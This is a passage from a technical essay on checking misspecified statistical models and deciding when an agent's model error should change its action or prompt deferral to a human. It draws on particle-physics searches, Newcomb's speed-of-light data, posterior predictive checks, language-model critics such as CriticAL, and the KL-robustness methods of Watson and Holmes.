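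When r is unknown, Kania and colleagues suggest reporting the tolerance factor, the largest tolerance at which the data still reject the model. Under mild conditions, it is a lower confidence bound on the distance between the model and the truth. Readers can compare it with how far off they think the simulator is. CMS did something similar by hand with its top-quark excess. It tried other simulators and exaggerated errors, such as those in the jet energy scale, far beyond their expected range, and the excess remained under every variation.

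All of these methods set the tolerance by how wrong the simulator might be. That suits a physicist deciding whether to announce a discovery, since simulator error is one of the main causes of false discovery claims. But a tolerance set this way doesn't show whether an agent's model is wrong in a way that should change what the agent does.

### Errors of the same size with different consequences

The top-quark excess is about 1% of top pairs, according to CERN Courier's *Quasi-bound candidate* (2025). Adding 1% to a distribution moves it by at most 0.01 in total variation. If physicists had accepted any error of up to 0.01, they would have had no grounds for rejecting the baseline and would have missed toponium. A simulator that misplaced 1% of the pairs smoothly across the whole energy range could be equally far from the truth in total variation, but hardly anyone searching for a new particle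 would care.

The same thing happens with the harmless error (0.50 instead of 0.51) and the ruinous one (one in a million instead of one in ten thousand). Their total variation distances are 0.01 and about 0.0001, so a tolerance of 0.001 flags the harmless error and passes the ruinous one, when it should do the opposite. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 passes the harmless error, but it also passes a disaster risk of 1%, at which the agent loses about 10,000 per action. Catching every risk above the break-even point of one in 100,000 would require a tolerance below 0.00001, and with enough data the agent would again defer over the harmless error.

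KL divergence ranks these two errors correctly only by coincidence. If the first event's true probability were 0.60, the divergence would be 0.02 nats, about 50 times that of the ruinous error, yet acting on the model would still be the right choice.

Physicists sometimes avoid the problem by allowing for errors of a certain shape instead of a certain size. In *Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background*, Yi, Alison and Kuusela (2026) study collisions that produce four jets from b-quarks, which might reveal pairs of Higgs bosons. Nobody can accurately simulate the ordinary events of this type, so Yi and colleagues substitute events in which the detector attributes only three of the four jets to b-quarks, although they know that the two kinds of event differ.

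They divide both samples into a signal region, where new physics should be concentrated, and a control region, where it should be rare. If the stand-in sample had 9,000 events in the control region and 1,000 in the signal region, and the real sample had 1,800 in the control region, they would expect 1,800 × 1,000/9,000 = 200 ordinary events in the real sample's signal region. A count well above 200 would suggest something new. The stand-in can have five times too many events without affecting this estimate, as long as it has five times too many in each region.

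To find suitable regions, they train a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of event is in the real sample than in the stand-in. They then blur the data with random noise, estimate this ratio again, and define the signal region as the events whose original ratio is high compared with the blurred one. Blurring removes sharp features and leaves gradual ones, so the comparison picks out sharp differences between the samples. The method assumes that a new particle would produce a sharp feature and that the stand-in's errors vary gradually. In simulated collisions, it found signals of several types without biasing the estimate of the background. The method could miss new physics that changed the data gradually, however large the effect, because the change would look like an error in the stand-in.

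## Speed-of-light measurements: choosing what the check looks at

Yi and colleagues designed their search to ignore gradual errors, because they expected new physics to be sharp. Bayesian statisticians checking a model must similarly choose which feature of the data to compare with the model's predictions. Speed-of-light measurements from 1882 show how much the result of a check depends on that choice.

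The astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light over a 7,442-metre round trip between his laboratory and a mirror at the Washington Monument. Statisticians usually write his 66 readings as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds, so a reading of 28 means 24,828 nanoseconds. Sixty-four of the readings lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* (Gelman et al.) fits a normal curve to all 66 readings and checks it in several ways.

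### Simulating the experiment again

Fitting the curve by Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ in light of the data. With a vague prior, the posterior for Newcomb's readings centres on a mean of about 26.2 and a standard deviation of about 10.7. *BDA lecture 8a*, a set of slides that accompanies the textbook, explains how to carry out a posterior predictive check from there:

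1. Draw one value of μ and one of σ from the posterior.
2. Draw 66 values from the normal curve with that mean and standard deviation. These form a replicated dataset, meaning what Newcomb might have recorded if he had repeated the experiment and the model were true.
3. Compute a test quantity, such as the smallest value, for the replicated dataset.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the test quantity for the real data falls among the replicated ones.

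The smallest value in a replicated dataset is usually close to zero. Newcomb's smallest value was −44, and a replicated dataset has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a value that low.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, summarize such a comparison with the posterior predictive p-value:

p = Pr[ T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ]

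Here y is the real data, y_rep is a replicated dataset, and T is the test quantity. The probability p accounts for uncertainty about μ and σ and for chance variation in new data. A value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely reproduces this feature of the data. For Newcomb's smallest value, p is almost exactly 1.

Gelman and colleagues also allow test quantities that depend on the unknown parameters, written θ:

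p = Pr[ D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y ]

A brain-imaging problem motivated the posterior predictive chi-square check. A scanner had sorted about 6 million gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins, and the model reconstructed a non-negative image of the brain from them. The best-fitting image had a chi-square total of about 30,000, and anything above about 23,000 was enough to rule the model out. But if a better model had brought the total down to 22,000, nobody could have told whether that was still too high, because the total should be lower when the analyst has fitted more parameters, and it is hard to count the parameters in a continuous, non-negative image. The posterior predictive check makes the count unnecessary. For each image drawn from the posterior, the analyst computes one chi-square total for the real data and another for a replicated dataset, and records which is larger.

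### What the normal curve gets right and wrong

The textbook uses a quantity of this kind to check whether the middle of Newcomb's data is symmetric. It compares the sixth-largest reading with the sixth-smallest:

D = |y₍₆₁₎ − μ| − |y₍₆₎ − μ|

Those readings are 36 and 20. If μ is 26.2, the first is 9.8 above it and the second is 6.2 below it, so D is 3.6. The textbook reports a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and states that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk repeated the calculation with a million simulations and got 0.208 (*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, 2005).

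The table below adds two more quantities. The p-values for the smallest and largest readings are approximate calculations from the fitted curve.

| Test quantity | Newcomb's data | p-value | A decision that could depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 115 | about 0.5 | How many readings to average |
| Symmetry of the middle | 3.6 | 0.21 | Whether to discard equally many readings from each end |
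| Smallest reading | −44 | above 0.999999 | Whether to rely on a single reading |
| Largest reading | 40 | about 0.996 | How long a delay the detector must allow for |

The fitted curve fails on the largest reading because the smallest reading, −44, makes it much wider. That one reading accounts for about two thirds of the total squared deviation from the mean. The widened curve typically predicts a largest reading of about 50, well above anything Newcomb recorded. Someone designing a detector from this curve would allow for delays that never occur, but this would do little harm.

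The curve's failure to fit the smallest reading matters more to someone who has to act on a single measurement than to someone who averages them all. One of Newcomb's 66 readings was 70 nanoseconds below the average, yet the curve gives a reading that low a probability of less than one in 100 million. Leaving out both outliers, however, changes the average by only 1.5 nanoseconds.

None of these checks can reveal the error that mattered most to Newcomb. According to Hjort and colleagues, the accepted speed of light corresponds to 33.0 on his scale. The normal curve gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 23.6 to 28.9, and leaving out the two outliers gives 26.5 to 29.0. His readings were too low on the whole, and a model fitted to them produces replicated datasets with the same bias, so comparing these with the real data doesn't reveal it. To find the bias, Newcomb would have needed a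 measurement by another method.

### Quantities that a model fits automatically

The variance of Newcomb's readings is a poor test quantity for a similar reason. Fitting a normal curve sets its spread parameter to match the data. The replicated datasets therefore have about the same variance as Newcomb's readings, even though two outliers produced most of the variance in his readings.

Hjort and colleagues work this out exactly for the mean. Suppose n readings come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean θ, and the test quantity is the distance between the sample average and θ. In a replicated dataset, the average varies around θ with a standard deviation of σ/√n. In the real data, the average is known and θ is uncertain, but with a flat prior θ varies around the average with the same standard deviation. The two distances therefore have the same distribution,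 so each is larger half the time and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are.

*BDA lecture 8a* recommends checking quantities whose distribution hardly depends on the model's parameters. It calls the mean, the default in a widely used plotting package, "usually bad".

This complicates testing only the features on which a decision depends, because the model was often built to fit those features. For example, the agent that should act whenever an event's probability exceeds 0.40 might estimate that probability from its own record. Datasets replicated from the estimate will then have about the same frequency of the event as the record, so a check on that frequency will pass whether or not the estimate will hold in future. To test whether it will hold, the agent has to compare its predictions with data it did not use for fitting.

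Choosing a better quantity does not help the agent that risks losing 1,000,000 either, as long as its record contains no disasters.

### The dispute over calibration

When a model is true, an ordinary p-value is uniformly distributed, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 instead. Meng proved that under a true model they fall below any level α at most 2α of the time. A 5% cutoff could therefore give false alarms in up to 10% of datasets, but in practice it usually gives them in fewer than 5%. Because the check rejects so few datasets when the model is true, it will often fail to detect a false model too.

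Gelman (2013) defends these p-values in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disputed this in an email exchange, which Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Gelman says he wants to learn which aspects of the data a model fails to reproduce, usually so that he can improve it, rather than to reject false models as often as possible. He prefers to look at graphs. When he uses a p-value, he reads it directly as a probability. A value of 0.2 means that, if the model is right, there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's test quantity will be at least as large as today's.

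Greenland objects that the method uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to judge the fit, and that this makes the model look better than it is. He compares it to testing a classifier on the examples that trained it. Gelman replies that the p-value is a probability conditional on the data, and in that sense uses them once. Newcomb's readings show the effect that worries Greenland. The reading of −44 is 6.5 standard deviations below the mean of a curve fitted to all 66 readings, but 11.4 below the mean of a curve fitted to the other 65. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) discusses a technique that likewise compares each observation with the prediction of a model fitted to the rest.

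Their sharpest disagreement concerns one of Gelman's two examples. An analyst's prior for an unknown quantity θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The analyst measures θ with an error whose standard deviation is 1 and gets 500. The posterior for θ centres on 499.95. Under that posterior, the p-value for the measurement is 0.486, which gives no sign of a problem. A p-value calibrated to be uniform would be 0.0000003, because the prior made a measurement of 500 extremely unlikely.

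Gelman prefers 0.486. The prior has almost no influence on the final estimate, which would have been practically the same with a prior standard deviation of 50 or 5,000. Greenland thinks a measurement so far from what the analyst expected points to an identifiable problem, such as miscoded data or fraud, and that the analyst should investigate before combining the measurement with the prior.

Whether an agent should defer depends on what it will do next. If it only has to predict further readings from the same instrument, the estimate of 500 is good enough. If it is about to give a patient a dose based on that reading, and someone may have entered the number in the wrong units, the conflict with the prior is a good reason to ask a human. In the same exchange, Gelman makes the related point that a model with a vague prior and plenty of data on every group can predict new data from those groups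 well and still fail badly on a new group. A hospital manager could use such a model for existing wards but should not use it to plan a new one.

Greenland suggests reporting a calibrated or prior-based check alongside the posterior one as a practical compromise. Hjort and colleagues show how to calculate the calibrated version. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate a dataset from them, fit the model to it and compute its posterior predictive p-value. They repeat this many times and report the share of simulated p-values that are no larger than the p-value from the real data. This share is uniformly distributed if the model and prior are correct.

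Hjort and colleagues argue that a raw p-value means little without calibration. An analyst can't tell whether the 0.208 for Newcomb's readings is surprising without knowing how such p-values vary when the model is true. They also cite a case in which the raw p-value was 0.409 although the data conflicted seriously with the model. But calibration requires simulating from the prior, which is impossible with the textbook's prior for Newcomb's data because it is flat over an infinite range. The result also depends heavily on the prior chosen. The analyst still has to pick a test quantity, and Hjort and colleagues consider that choice crucial to the method's success.

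### Default tests instead of chosen ones

Uniform parametrization checks, a 2025 method, provide default tests for any model. The analyst rewrites the model so that all its randomness comes from independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, called u-values. For a reading from a normal curve, the u-value is the share of the curve that lies below the reading. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, uses them to convert the data to u-values and tests whether the u-values are evenly spread. If the model and prior are correct, the u-values will be evenly spread, apart from chance and any errors in computing the posterior.

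Under a normal curve with a mean of 26.2 and a standard deviation of 10.7, Newcomb's 64 ordinary readings have u-values between 0.17 and 0.90. The other two readings, −2 and −44, have u-values of 0.004 and practically zero. If the curve fit, the 66 u-values would be spread roughly evenly, with about 11 between 0.004 and 0.17 and six or seven above 0.90, but there are none in either range. The curve is therefore too wide for most of the readings and far too narrow for the −44 reading, and the analyst can see this without having thought to look at the smallest value.

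These checks have the correct false-alarm rate at any sample size. An agent that revises its model after each failure can also divide a fixed total false-alarm probability among successive checks, so that repeated testing alone does not lead to an alarm. Parameters have u-values too, so the method would detect the conflict in Gelman's example, where the u-value for θ would be almost exactly 1.

Default tests make the analyst less likely to overlook a serious failure. But given enough data, a default test for any unevenness will reject even a slightly wrong model, causing needless deferrals that checking a well-chosen quantity would avoid.

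### When a language model picks the quantities

A check can miss the failure that matters if the analyst picks the wrong test quantity. An analyst who looked only at the variance and symmetry of Newcomb's readings would have accepted the normal curve. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a stricter standard, under which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have found a flaw, had there been one. Brian Haig explains this standard in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*.

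An analyst can apply Mayo's standard by simulating the failure that would do harm and counting how often the check detects it. Suppose that, in the long run, one reading in 66 is as bad as −44. A check on the smallest value will almost always detect such a reading if one occurs. But 37% of datasets of 66 readings will not contain one, so even a check on the right quantity would miss this failure more than a third of the time.

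*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the quantities. The system gives GPT-4 Turbo a description of the dataset and the statistical model's code, and GPT-4 Turbo writes each test quantity as a short program. The system then runs each program on the real data and on replicated datasets to get a p-value. Testing 24 quantities gives 24 chances of a false alarm, so the system multiplies each p-value by 24. A quantity therefore needs a raw p-value of about 0.002 or less to be significant at 5%.

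Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated data for which they knew whether the model was wrong. In one case, the model was a normal curve but the data came from a distribution with heavier tails. The language model proposed checking kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Across all cases, the system detected more of the wrong models than a check on the mean and variance did at every false-alarm rate, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance level. The mean and variance check is easy for a normal curve to pass, though, because the curve fits both automatically.

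In another experiment, the data were simulated radon levels in houses, and the model left out whether each measurement came from the basement or the first floor. Li and colleagues generated 20 critiques, of which five were statistically significant. Four of the five identified the missing floor variable. The fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong, but it didn't indicate why. When a second language model revised the radon model in response to this critique, it added variables indiscriminately. Revisions based on a simpler critic, which used the data and the predictions but ran no tests, also often added irrelevant variables.

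The language model often proposed quantities for subgroups, such as the difference in spread between basement and first-floor measurements. These revealed failures that did not show up in the same quantity computed over all the data. Li and colleagues also used the critiques to revise expert-written models of real datasets, and the revised model predicted better by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets.

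The system also missed an elementary failure. For a dataset of mesquite bush yields, the statistical model sometimes predicted a negative yield. Li and colleagues say the language model failed to suggest a suitable transformation of the data because it is not shown the data or the predictions. A person who plotted the predictions would have noticed the problem immediately.

Several later systems also automate the criticism of models:

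- *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses the method of Li and colleagues in a loop that develops models of human behaviour. A critic agent reports only statistically significant failures, and the next round of candidate models tries to correct them.
- *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) deals with statistical models that language models have written. Such a program can run and return numbers although its assumptions are wrong, so the system uses posterior predictive checks and other calibration tests to find faults and guide repairs.
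- *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) turns published modelling advice into 17 automatic tests and tries them on 59 models. The tests involve random simulation, so they can give different results on the same model. How often this happens seems to depend more on the complexity of the model than on the property tested.

Automation makes it easy to examine many quantities, but it doesn't determine which of them matter. Li and colleagues ask the language model for quantities that will reveal discrepancies between the model being checked and the data, without mentioning any decision that depends on that model. Adding more quantities in the hope of covering every decision would make the check less sensitive to the one failure that could do harm, because with 240 quantities instead of 24, each would need a raw p-value of about 0.0002. A designer who knows the decision could describe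 it to the language model and ask for a few relevant quantities, or use the loss itself as the test quantity.

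## Watson and Holmes: would a slightly wrong model change the best action?

In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2015), the statisticians James Watson and Chris Holmes judge a misspecified model by how it affects the decision it is used for. They begin with an analyst who fits a normal curve to data from an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. Suppose the waits average 10 minutes. Their standard deviation is then also 10 minutes, and with plenty of data the fitted curve has the same mean and standard deviation. The misspecification therefore does not matter to anyone who needs only the average wait.

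The normal curve gives the right average wait but the wrong probability for an interval. The true chance of waiting less than five minutes is 39%, but the curve puts only 15% between zero and five minutes, and it puts another 16% below zero, which is impossible for a wait. A clinic could safely use the curve to plan staffing from the average, but would badly understate its service if it used the curve to advertise how many patients it saw within five minutes.

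### The distribution of losses

Watson and Holmes recommend starting with the losses. The analyst draws many values of the unknown quantity θ from the working model, which is usually a posterior distribution, and computes the loss of each action at each value. Sorting these losses shows how much of an action's expected loss comes from rare outcomes with large losses. One useful summary is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes, which people in finance call conditional value at risk. At q = 1 this is the ordinary expected loss, and as q falls towards zero, only the worst outcomes count. Watson and Holmes suggest lowering q from 1 and noting where the action preferred at q = 1 first stops having the lowest average loss.

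Acting stops being better than doing nothing at q = 0.83 for the harmless error (0.50 instead of 0.51) and at q = 0.1 for the ruinous one (one in a million instead of one in ten thousand). Averaging over the worst fraction q can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/q, so acting is still better if the model understates the chance of losing by a factor of up to 1.2 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

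The losses determine how large an error the decision can tolerate, but the agent also needs to know how large an error is plausible. Judged by tolerance alone, the harmless model looks like the more fragile of the two. But a thousand observations can determine a frequency near one half to within about three percentage points, so a factor of 1.2 would be a large error. The same number of observations provides almost no information about a risk of one in a million, for which even a factor of 10 is a small error.

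### The worst model within a given distance

To measure the size of an error, Watson and Holmes use KL divergence, following the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Write π_I for the working model and π for some other distribution of θ. The KL ball of radius C contains every π that satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_I) = ∫ π(θ) ln[π(θ)/π_I(θ)] dθ ≤ C

Here θ includes only the quantities that enter the loss, so an error elsewhere in a large model does not count toward the radius.

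Which distribution in the ball gives an action the highest expected loss? One way to find it is to charge for distance. Choose a positive number λ and look for the π that maximizes

E_π[L] − KL(π ‖ π_I)/λ

where E_π[L] is the expected loss under π. Now define a tilted distribution,

π_λ(θ) = π_I(θ) · exp(λL(θ)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(λL) under the working model, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to be maximized into

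(ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ))/λ

Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so the tilted distribution π_λ is the worst case. Raising λ moves π_λ further from the working model, and the analyst raises λ until the divergence between them equals C.

The worst case thus contains the same outcomes as the working model, with more weight on those with higher losses. An analyst who already has simulated values of θ can compute it by weighting each one in proportion to exp(λL), without refitting anything. Watson and Holmes also show that, as λ rises from zero, the expected loss at first rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. For a small ball, the worst case therefore raises the expected loss by about √(2C) standard deviations of the loss.

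### The radius at which the action changes

To find out whether a model error could change the best action, the analyst has to compare two actions under the same distribution. Choosing the action with the mildest worst case is cautious, but it compares actions under different distributions, at most one of which can be true.

Watson and Holmes do this by tilting the working model towards outcomes with a larger loss difference, L_a − L_b, where a is the preferred action and b is an alternative. The expected difference starts below zero and rises with the tilt parameter λ. The KL divergence at which it reaches zero is a critical radius, because a remains better than b under every distribution closer to the working model. With several alternatives, the analyst calculates a radius for each and takes the smallest.

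Watson and Holmes's main application is choosing a schedule for breast cancer screening. The model simulates the age at which a woman develops a tumour that screening could detect, the time until the tumour causes symptoms, and her age at death. Each screen adds 0.001 to the loss, and a cancer adds 1 if screening misses it or comes too late. Of the 32 schedules they compared, starting at age 59 and screening every 15 months had the lowest expected loss.

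About a tenth of the outcomes account for most of that expected loss. For this schedule, Watson and Holmes computed the worst case at KL divergences of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3, which are equivalent to moving roughly 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability to outcomes with higher losses. They found that small errors in the model are enough to change the choice of schedule. Even within a small KL divergence of the working model, starting at 55 with the same interval has a lower worst-case loss than starting at 59, and under some distributions very close to the working model, 59 is no longer the best starting age.

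This matters little here because similar schedules have almost the same expected loss. Watson and Holmes therefore distinguish decision robustness, where an error does not change the best action, from loss robustness, where it hardly changes the expected loss. The screening problem has loss robustness but not decision robustness. An agent that deferred whenever a small error could change its best action would ask a doctor to choose between two schedules that are about equally good. It should also compute the regret, which is small here.

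Watson and Holmes also offer a less severe test, in which the analyst randomly reweights the simulated outcomes many times and counts how often each action comes out best. The two tests can disagree, as in a fictitious decision about funding a vaccine, where keeping the existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss but a wider spread of losses. In the KL test, a very small ball is enough to favour the vaccine, but under random reweighting the existing treatment remains at least as likely to be the best choice, even when the perturbations are large. An agent could rely on random reweighting if it expects errors in no particular direction, but it should look at the KL test if it fears its model has missed something bad.

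### The two examples again

In the two running examples, θ is whether the event or the disaster occurs on the next action, and tilting only changes its probability. The critical radius is the KL divergence between the model's probability and the break-even probability.

| | 0.50 instead of 0.51 | One in a million instead of one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the actual error | 0.0002 nats | 0.00036 nats |
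| Probability at which the best action changes | 0.40 | one in 100,000 |
| Critical radius | 0.020 nats | 0.000014 nats |

The two errors are almost equally hard to detect, but their critical radii, the sizes at which they would change the best action, differ by a factor of more than 1,400. The harmless error is a hundredth of its critical radius, while the ruinous one is about 26 times its own.

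Comparing against a critical radius works where a fixed tolerance failed, because the radius is calculated from the 0.40, the 10 and the 1,000,000. Its only errors are overcautious, because a ball that reaches 0.60, where acting would be even better, also reaches 0.40. The agent would have to use what it knows about the direction of the error to distinguish an error toward 0.60 from one toward 0.40.

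### How large a ball?

The agent never sees the first row of that table. It can compute the critical radius, but it has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, consider this judgement the weak point of the method. They like tying robustness to a specific decision, but they find KL neighbourhoods too abstract for intuition or subject knowledge to help anyone choose C. Watson and Holmes themselves call the calibration an open problem.

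Worse, a fixed radius can give what Robert and Rousseau call a "fake impression of robustness". With a large dataset, the posterior for a parameter is very narrow even if the model is badly wrong. A KL ball around a narrow posterior contains only other narrow distributions centred on nearly the same value, so the preferred action stays the same under all of them.

A Kullback-Leibler ball around the posterior can fall far short of the true value, as Newcomb's speed-of-light readings show. The posterior for their mean centres on 26.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.3 nanoseconds, and the accepted value is 33.0. Shifting a normal curve by k standard deviations gives a divergence of k²/2 nats, so the ball would need a radius of about 13 nats to include a shift to the accepted value. A radius of 0.3, the largest in the screening study, allows a shift of only about one nanosecond. With four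 times as many readings and the same bias, the ball would reach only half as far.

This problem depends on which distribution the analyst puts the ball around. Individual readings have a standard deviation of about 10.7, which more data won't reduce, and shifting their distribution by 6.8 produces a KL divergence of only 0.2 nats. Watson and Holmes allow θ to be a future observation instead of a parameter, which is the safer choice for an agent worried about misspecification. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, separate doubt about which model in the class is right from doubt about whether the class contains the truth. Their agent considers a set of plausible models, which shrinks to a single model as the posterior narrows. This happens even if the truth is outside the class, so they add a separate KL-based allowance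 for misspecification.

There are several ways to choose the radius. Watson and Holmes suggest increasing it no further than the point where 1% of the simulated outcomes carry 99% of the weight. This limit keeps the calculation from depending on a handful of simulations, but it has little to do with how wrong the model is. Hansen and Sargent propose using the data to make the ball just large enough to include models that a test could not reliably distinguish from the working model, given the number of observations available.

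A version of this works for both examples. Suppose the agent has 1,000 observations of each. If the first event has occurred 51% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from about 0.48 to 0.54. The probability in that range furthest from the model is about 0.0034 nats away, well inside the critical radius of 0.020. If the disaster has never occurred, the data are compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3%, which is 0.021 nats from the model, or 1,500 times the critical radius for that decision. The agent can therefore act in the first case and should defer in the second, and it can work this out without knowing either true probability.

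A radius chosen this way shrinks as data accumulate, so it covers only errors that the existing data might not have revealed. If the process may change, or if the data share a bias as Newcomb's did, the agent has to allow for more error. Robert and Rousseau would rather drop the radius and set limits on a quantity that people understand. An engineer is unlikely to have an opinion about 0.000014 nats, but may well have one about whether a risk could be as high as one in 100,000. The agent can report the break-even probability and ask the engineer whether the risk could be that high. This also interrupts a human once instead of at every failed test.

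Robert and Rousseau also doubt that the model should be the only thing questioned. In Bayesian decision theory, the model and the loss function affect the choice only through their product, so an error in one can have the same effect as an error in the other. In the first example, the agent loses 4 if the event does not occur. If the true loss were above 6.24, acting would be the wrong choice at a probability of 0.51, and no test of the probability model could reveal the error.

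### Errors outside the ball, and balls that are too large

Tilting only reweights outcomes to which the working model already gives positive probability. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, any distribution that gives it positive probability is infinitely far away in KL divergence, so it lies outside every ball of finite radius. If an agent's model leaves out a disaster, its chosen action will therefore still look best at every radius.

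Simulation can cause the same problem even when the model includes the disaster. If the agent draws 10,000 outcomes from a model in which the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them is a disaster. In that case, reweighting the outcomes cannot add one, and the method will rate acting as safe. An agent that uses simulated outcomes would have to generate the high-loss ones deliberately.

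An agent that tries to be safe can also make its ball too large. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that an analyst who allows for too many kinds of misspecification may have little of value left to say about the decision. A very large ball would nearly always contain some distribution under which the agent's action is a mistake, so the agent would defer as often as one that relied on a fit test.

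Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, give an example in which KL balls contain the wrong distributions. They fit a normal curve to data of which 20% are outliers, and the outliers pull the fit away from the process the analyst cares about. The true process is about 0.38 nats from the fitted model, but a distribution with too large a mean, which they call pathological, is only 0.18 nats away. A ball large enough to contain the true process must therefore also contain the pathological distribution, and planning for the worst case in that ball makes the decision needlessly cautious.

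They replace the fit with one that is less sensitive to outliers, and the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function in a chosen class. By this distance, the true process is 0.55 from the fitted model and the pathological one is 0.65, so a ball around the fitted model can include the true process and exclude the pathological one. When the model was misspecified, the method also did better than earlier ones on new data in two standard problems, ordering stock before demand is known and choosing an investment portfolio.

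This is an improvement only if the outliers really are contamination. In the ruinous example, the only apparent outlier would be the disaster itself, so a fit designed to discount outliers would discount the evidence the agent most needs.

### Stating what a wrong model is good for

An agent doesn't always need a ball to know that an error is harmless. Sometimes the mathematics of a model guarantees good predictions of one kind and promises nothing about others. Peter Grünwald, a statistician in the Netherlands, makes this point in a comment on Watson and Holmes. Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, considers a regression model that predicts an outcome Y from inputs X with a function θ(X), and assumes normally distributed errors with a fixed variance σ². If the model is wrong, its KL divergence from the truth is

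E[(Y − θ(X))²]/(2σ²) − constant

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions, divided by 2σ². The function that brings the model closest to the truth in KL divergence therefore also has the lowest average squared error, even if the errors aren't normally distributed. With enough data, Bayesian updating usually converges to that function.

This guarantee doesn't extend to absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. Under a normal curve, the median equals the mean, but the exponential waiting times have a mean of 10 minutes and a median of 6.9. Predicting 10 minimises the average squared error but gives an average absolute error of 7.4 minutes. Predicting the median would reduce that to 6.9 minutes. Grünwald suggests adding the loss that matters to the likelihood, so that fitting the model also favours good predictions by that loss. He accepts KL balls for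 losses that depend only on the action and the unknown parameters. He is more sceptical when the loss depends on data the analyst has already seen, because there is no uncertainty about those data to guard against.

Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, turns the idea into a general theory. He calls a distribution safe for predicting U from V if predictions based on it tend to turn out as well as they would if the distribution were accurate. A false distribution can still be safe for some purposes. One of his examples is a topic model, a program that sorts documents by subject and treats the words of a text as independent draws. It sorts documents well but is no use for predicting the next word of a sentence. Ordinary Bayesian inference will produce both kinds of prediction with no sign that the next-word predictions are worthless.

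His simplest worked case has two variables, each either 0 or 1. The decision maker knows that U equals 1 with probability 0.9. She will see V before she decides, but has no idea how U and V are related. If she considers every possible relation, then seeing V leaves her unable to rule out any probability for U from 0 to 1, and she knows less than before she looked. Grünwald has her ignore V and keep using 0.9, which is probably wrong once V is known. In symbols, he requires that for every candidate distribution P, every function g and every value v,

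E_P[g(U)] = E_P̃[g(U) | V = v]

where P̃ is the distribution she uses. Any loss that depends only on U and her action is such a function g, so her average loss will be exactly what she expects.

Whether her distribution is safe to use depends on the bet. Suppose she can pay 0.80 for a ticket that is worth 1 if U equals 1. She expects to gain 0.10 per ticket, and on average she will, however U and V are related. But if the seller can see V and offers tickets only when V equals 1, her gain depends on how U and V are related. If U is 0 whenever V is 1, she loses 0.80 on every ticket.

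Grünwald imagines every statistical analysis coming with a safety statement that lists the inferences its conclusions can support, though he concedes that the theory is still too complicated for people to adopt this practice. An agent deciding whether to defer could use such a list to identify the decisions in which it can ignore a failed fit test. The guarantee still assumes realizability, meaning that the true distribution is among the candidates. But the agent now needs this to hold for a broad set of possible errors rather than for a precise model, which is a much weaker assumption. In the ticket example, the decision maker only has to be right about the 0.9.

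### When doubt about the model changes nothing

Accounting for misspecification can also leave the original choice unchanged. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) study a researcher who wants to estimate a quantity such as the average effect of a treatment. Her model assumes that trial participants are a random sample of the population, but early participants may have recruited their friends. For each estimator, she takes the loss under each alternative distribution of the data, subtracts a penalty proportional to that distribution's KL divergence from her model, and judges the estimator by the largest result. She can also exclude distributions that conflict with the parts of the model she trusts.

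Under squared-error loss and with a large sample, a researcher who places no such restrictions on the error does best with maximum likelihood, the estimator she would use if she trusted the model completely. Maximum likelihood is also best if she trusts the model only about the mean of certain sample averages. If she also trusts it about their variability, the best estimator adds a linear correction. Economists often estimate a model they distrust from only some of its implications. Andrews and colleagues find that this is a mistake unless the economist is extremely averse to misspecification.

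The researcher must still set the penalty's scale, which is another form of the problem of choosing a radius. For researchers who can't choose, Andrews and colleagues look for estimators that do reasonably well at every level of aversion. In problems with a single parameter, two simple families of estimators do nearly as well as the best much more complicated ones.

Squared error penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, which is partly why the researcher's doubts cancel out. An agent risking 1,000,000 to gain 10 faces a lopsided loss, so doubt about its model should make it more cautious.

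### Deferring only when the action is in doubt

With these methods, an agent whose model fails a fit test could check whether the failure matters to its choice before deciding to defer. It lists the errors it considers plausible, including errors at least as large as the one detected, and calculates how much regret its preferred action could cause under each. If that action remains the best under all of them, the failed test is no reason to defer. The same is true if another action might be better but the regret is too small to justify taking the mentor's time, as it could easily be for the two screening schedules.

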